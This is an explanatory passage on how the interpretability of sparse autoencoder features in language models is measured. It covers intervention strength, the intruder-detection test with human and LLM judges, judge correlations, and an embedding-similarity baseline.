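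An intervention that is too weak barely changes the text, and one that is too strong turns it into nonsense. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used several strengths, chosen by how much they changed the model's next-token predictions. But holding a feature at a high value on every token may have a different effect from the feature's ordinary activity, which might be weak and occur on only one token in a thousand. A good intervention score is therefore somewhat weaker evidence about what a feature normally does than about what it can do.

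### Measuring interpretability without a label

If an interpretation shared by the explainer and simulator affects the score through the label, a researcher could score the feature without a label. In *intruder detection*, Paulo and Belrose show a judge five short passages, four that activate the same feature and one that doesn't. The judge tries to pick out the one that doesn't, and the feature's score is the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 20%.

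They tried this on 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. The human judges, who were the two researchers themselves, found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. The scores for individual features agreed closely between judges:

| Judges compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Human and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
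| Human and Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.87 |
| Claude and the larger Llama | 0.88 |
| Human and the smaller Llama | 0.64 |

On a smaller set of features, with only three to five questions each, the two humans' scores correlated at 0.87. The humans also found most features somewhat more interpretable than the language models did, which suggests that the models weren't relying on patterns that people can't see.

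Without a label, two models can't interpret its wording in the same unusual way, but the judge still has expectations about what passages can have in common. If the four active passages for the four-digit number feature come from history books, a judge may decide that they all mention years and correctly reject a passage without any numbers. The feature then gets full credit even though the judge is wrong about what it responds to. A feature might also respond very reliably to something few readers would notice, such as words whose third letter is "r", and score near chance.

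Human and language-model judges agree closely, but they would do so whether they were all right or all noticed the same familiar patterns. Their agreement therefore doesn't show how often each happens. A high intruder score means that readers can recognize the feature's activating text. Unlike simulation scoring, the intruder test doesn't score a description of the feature, so it can't give a false description a high score.

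Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the judge's reasoning with a similarity measurement. They used a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, to test whether a feature's active passages were more similar to one another than to inactive ones. The resulting scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human intruder scores. The embeddings mostly reflect a passage's general subject and depend little on which token is active. The embedding model needs less compute than a language model, but it also learned to measure similarity from human text, so it is not free of the same priors.

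A feature from a random, untrained network would probably do well on intruder detection too, because four passages containing "papers" are easy to tell from one without it.
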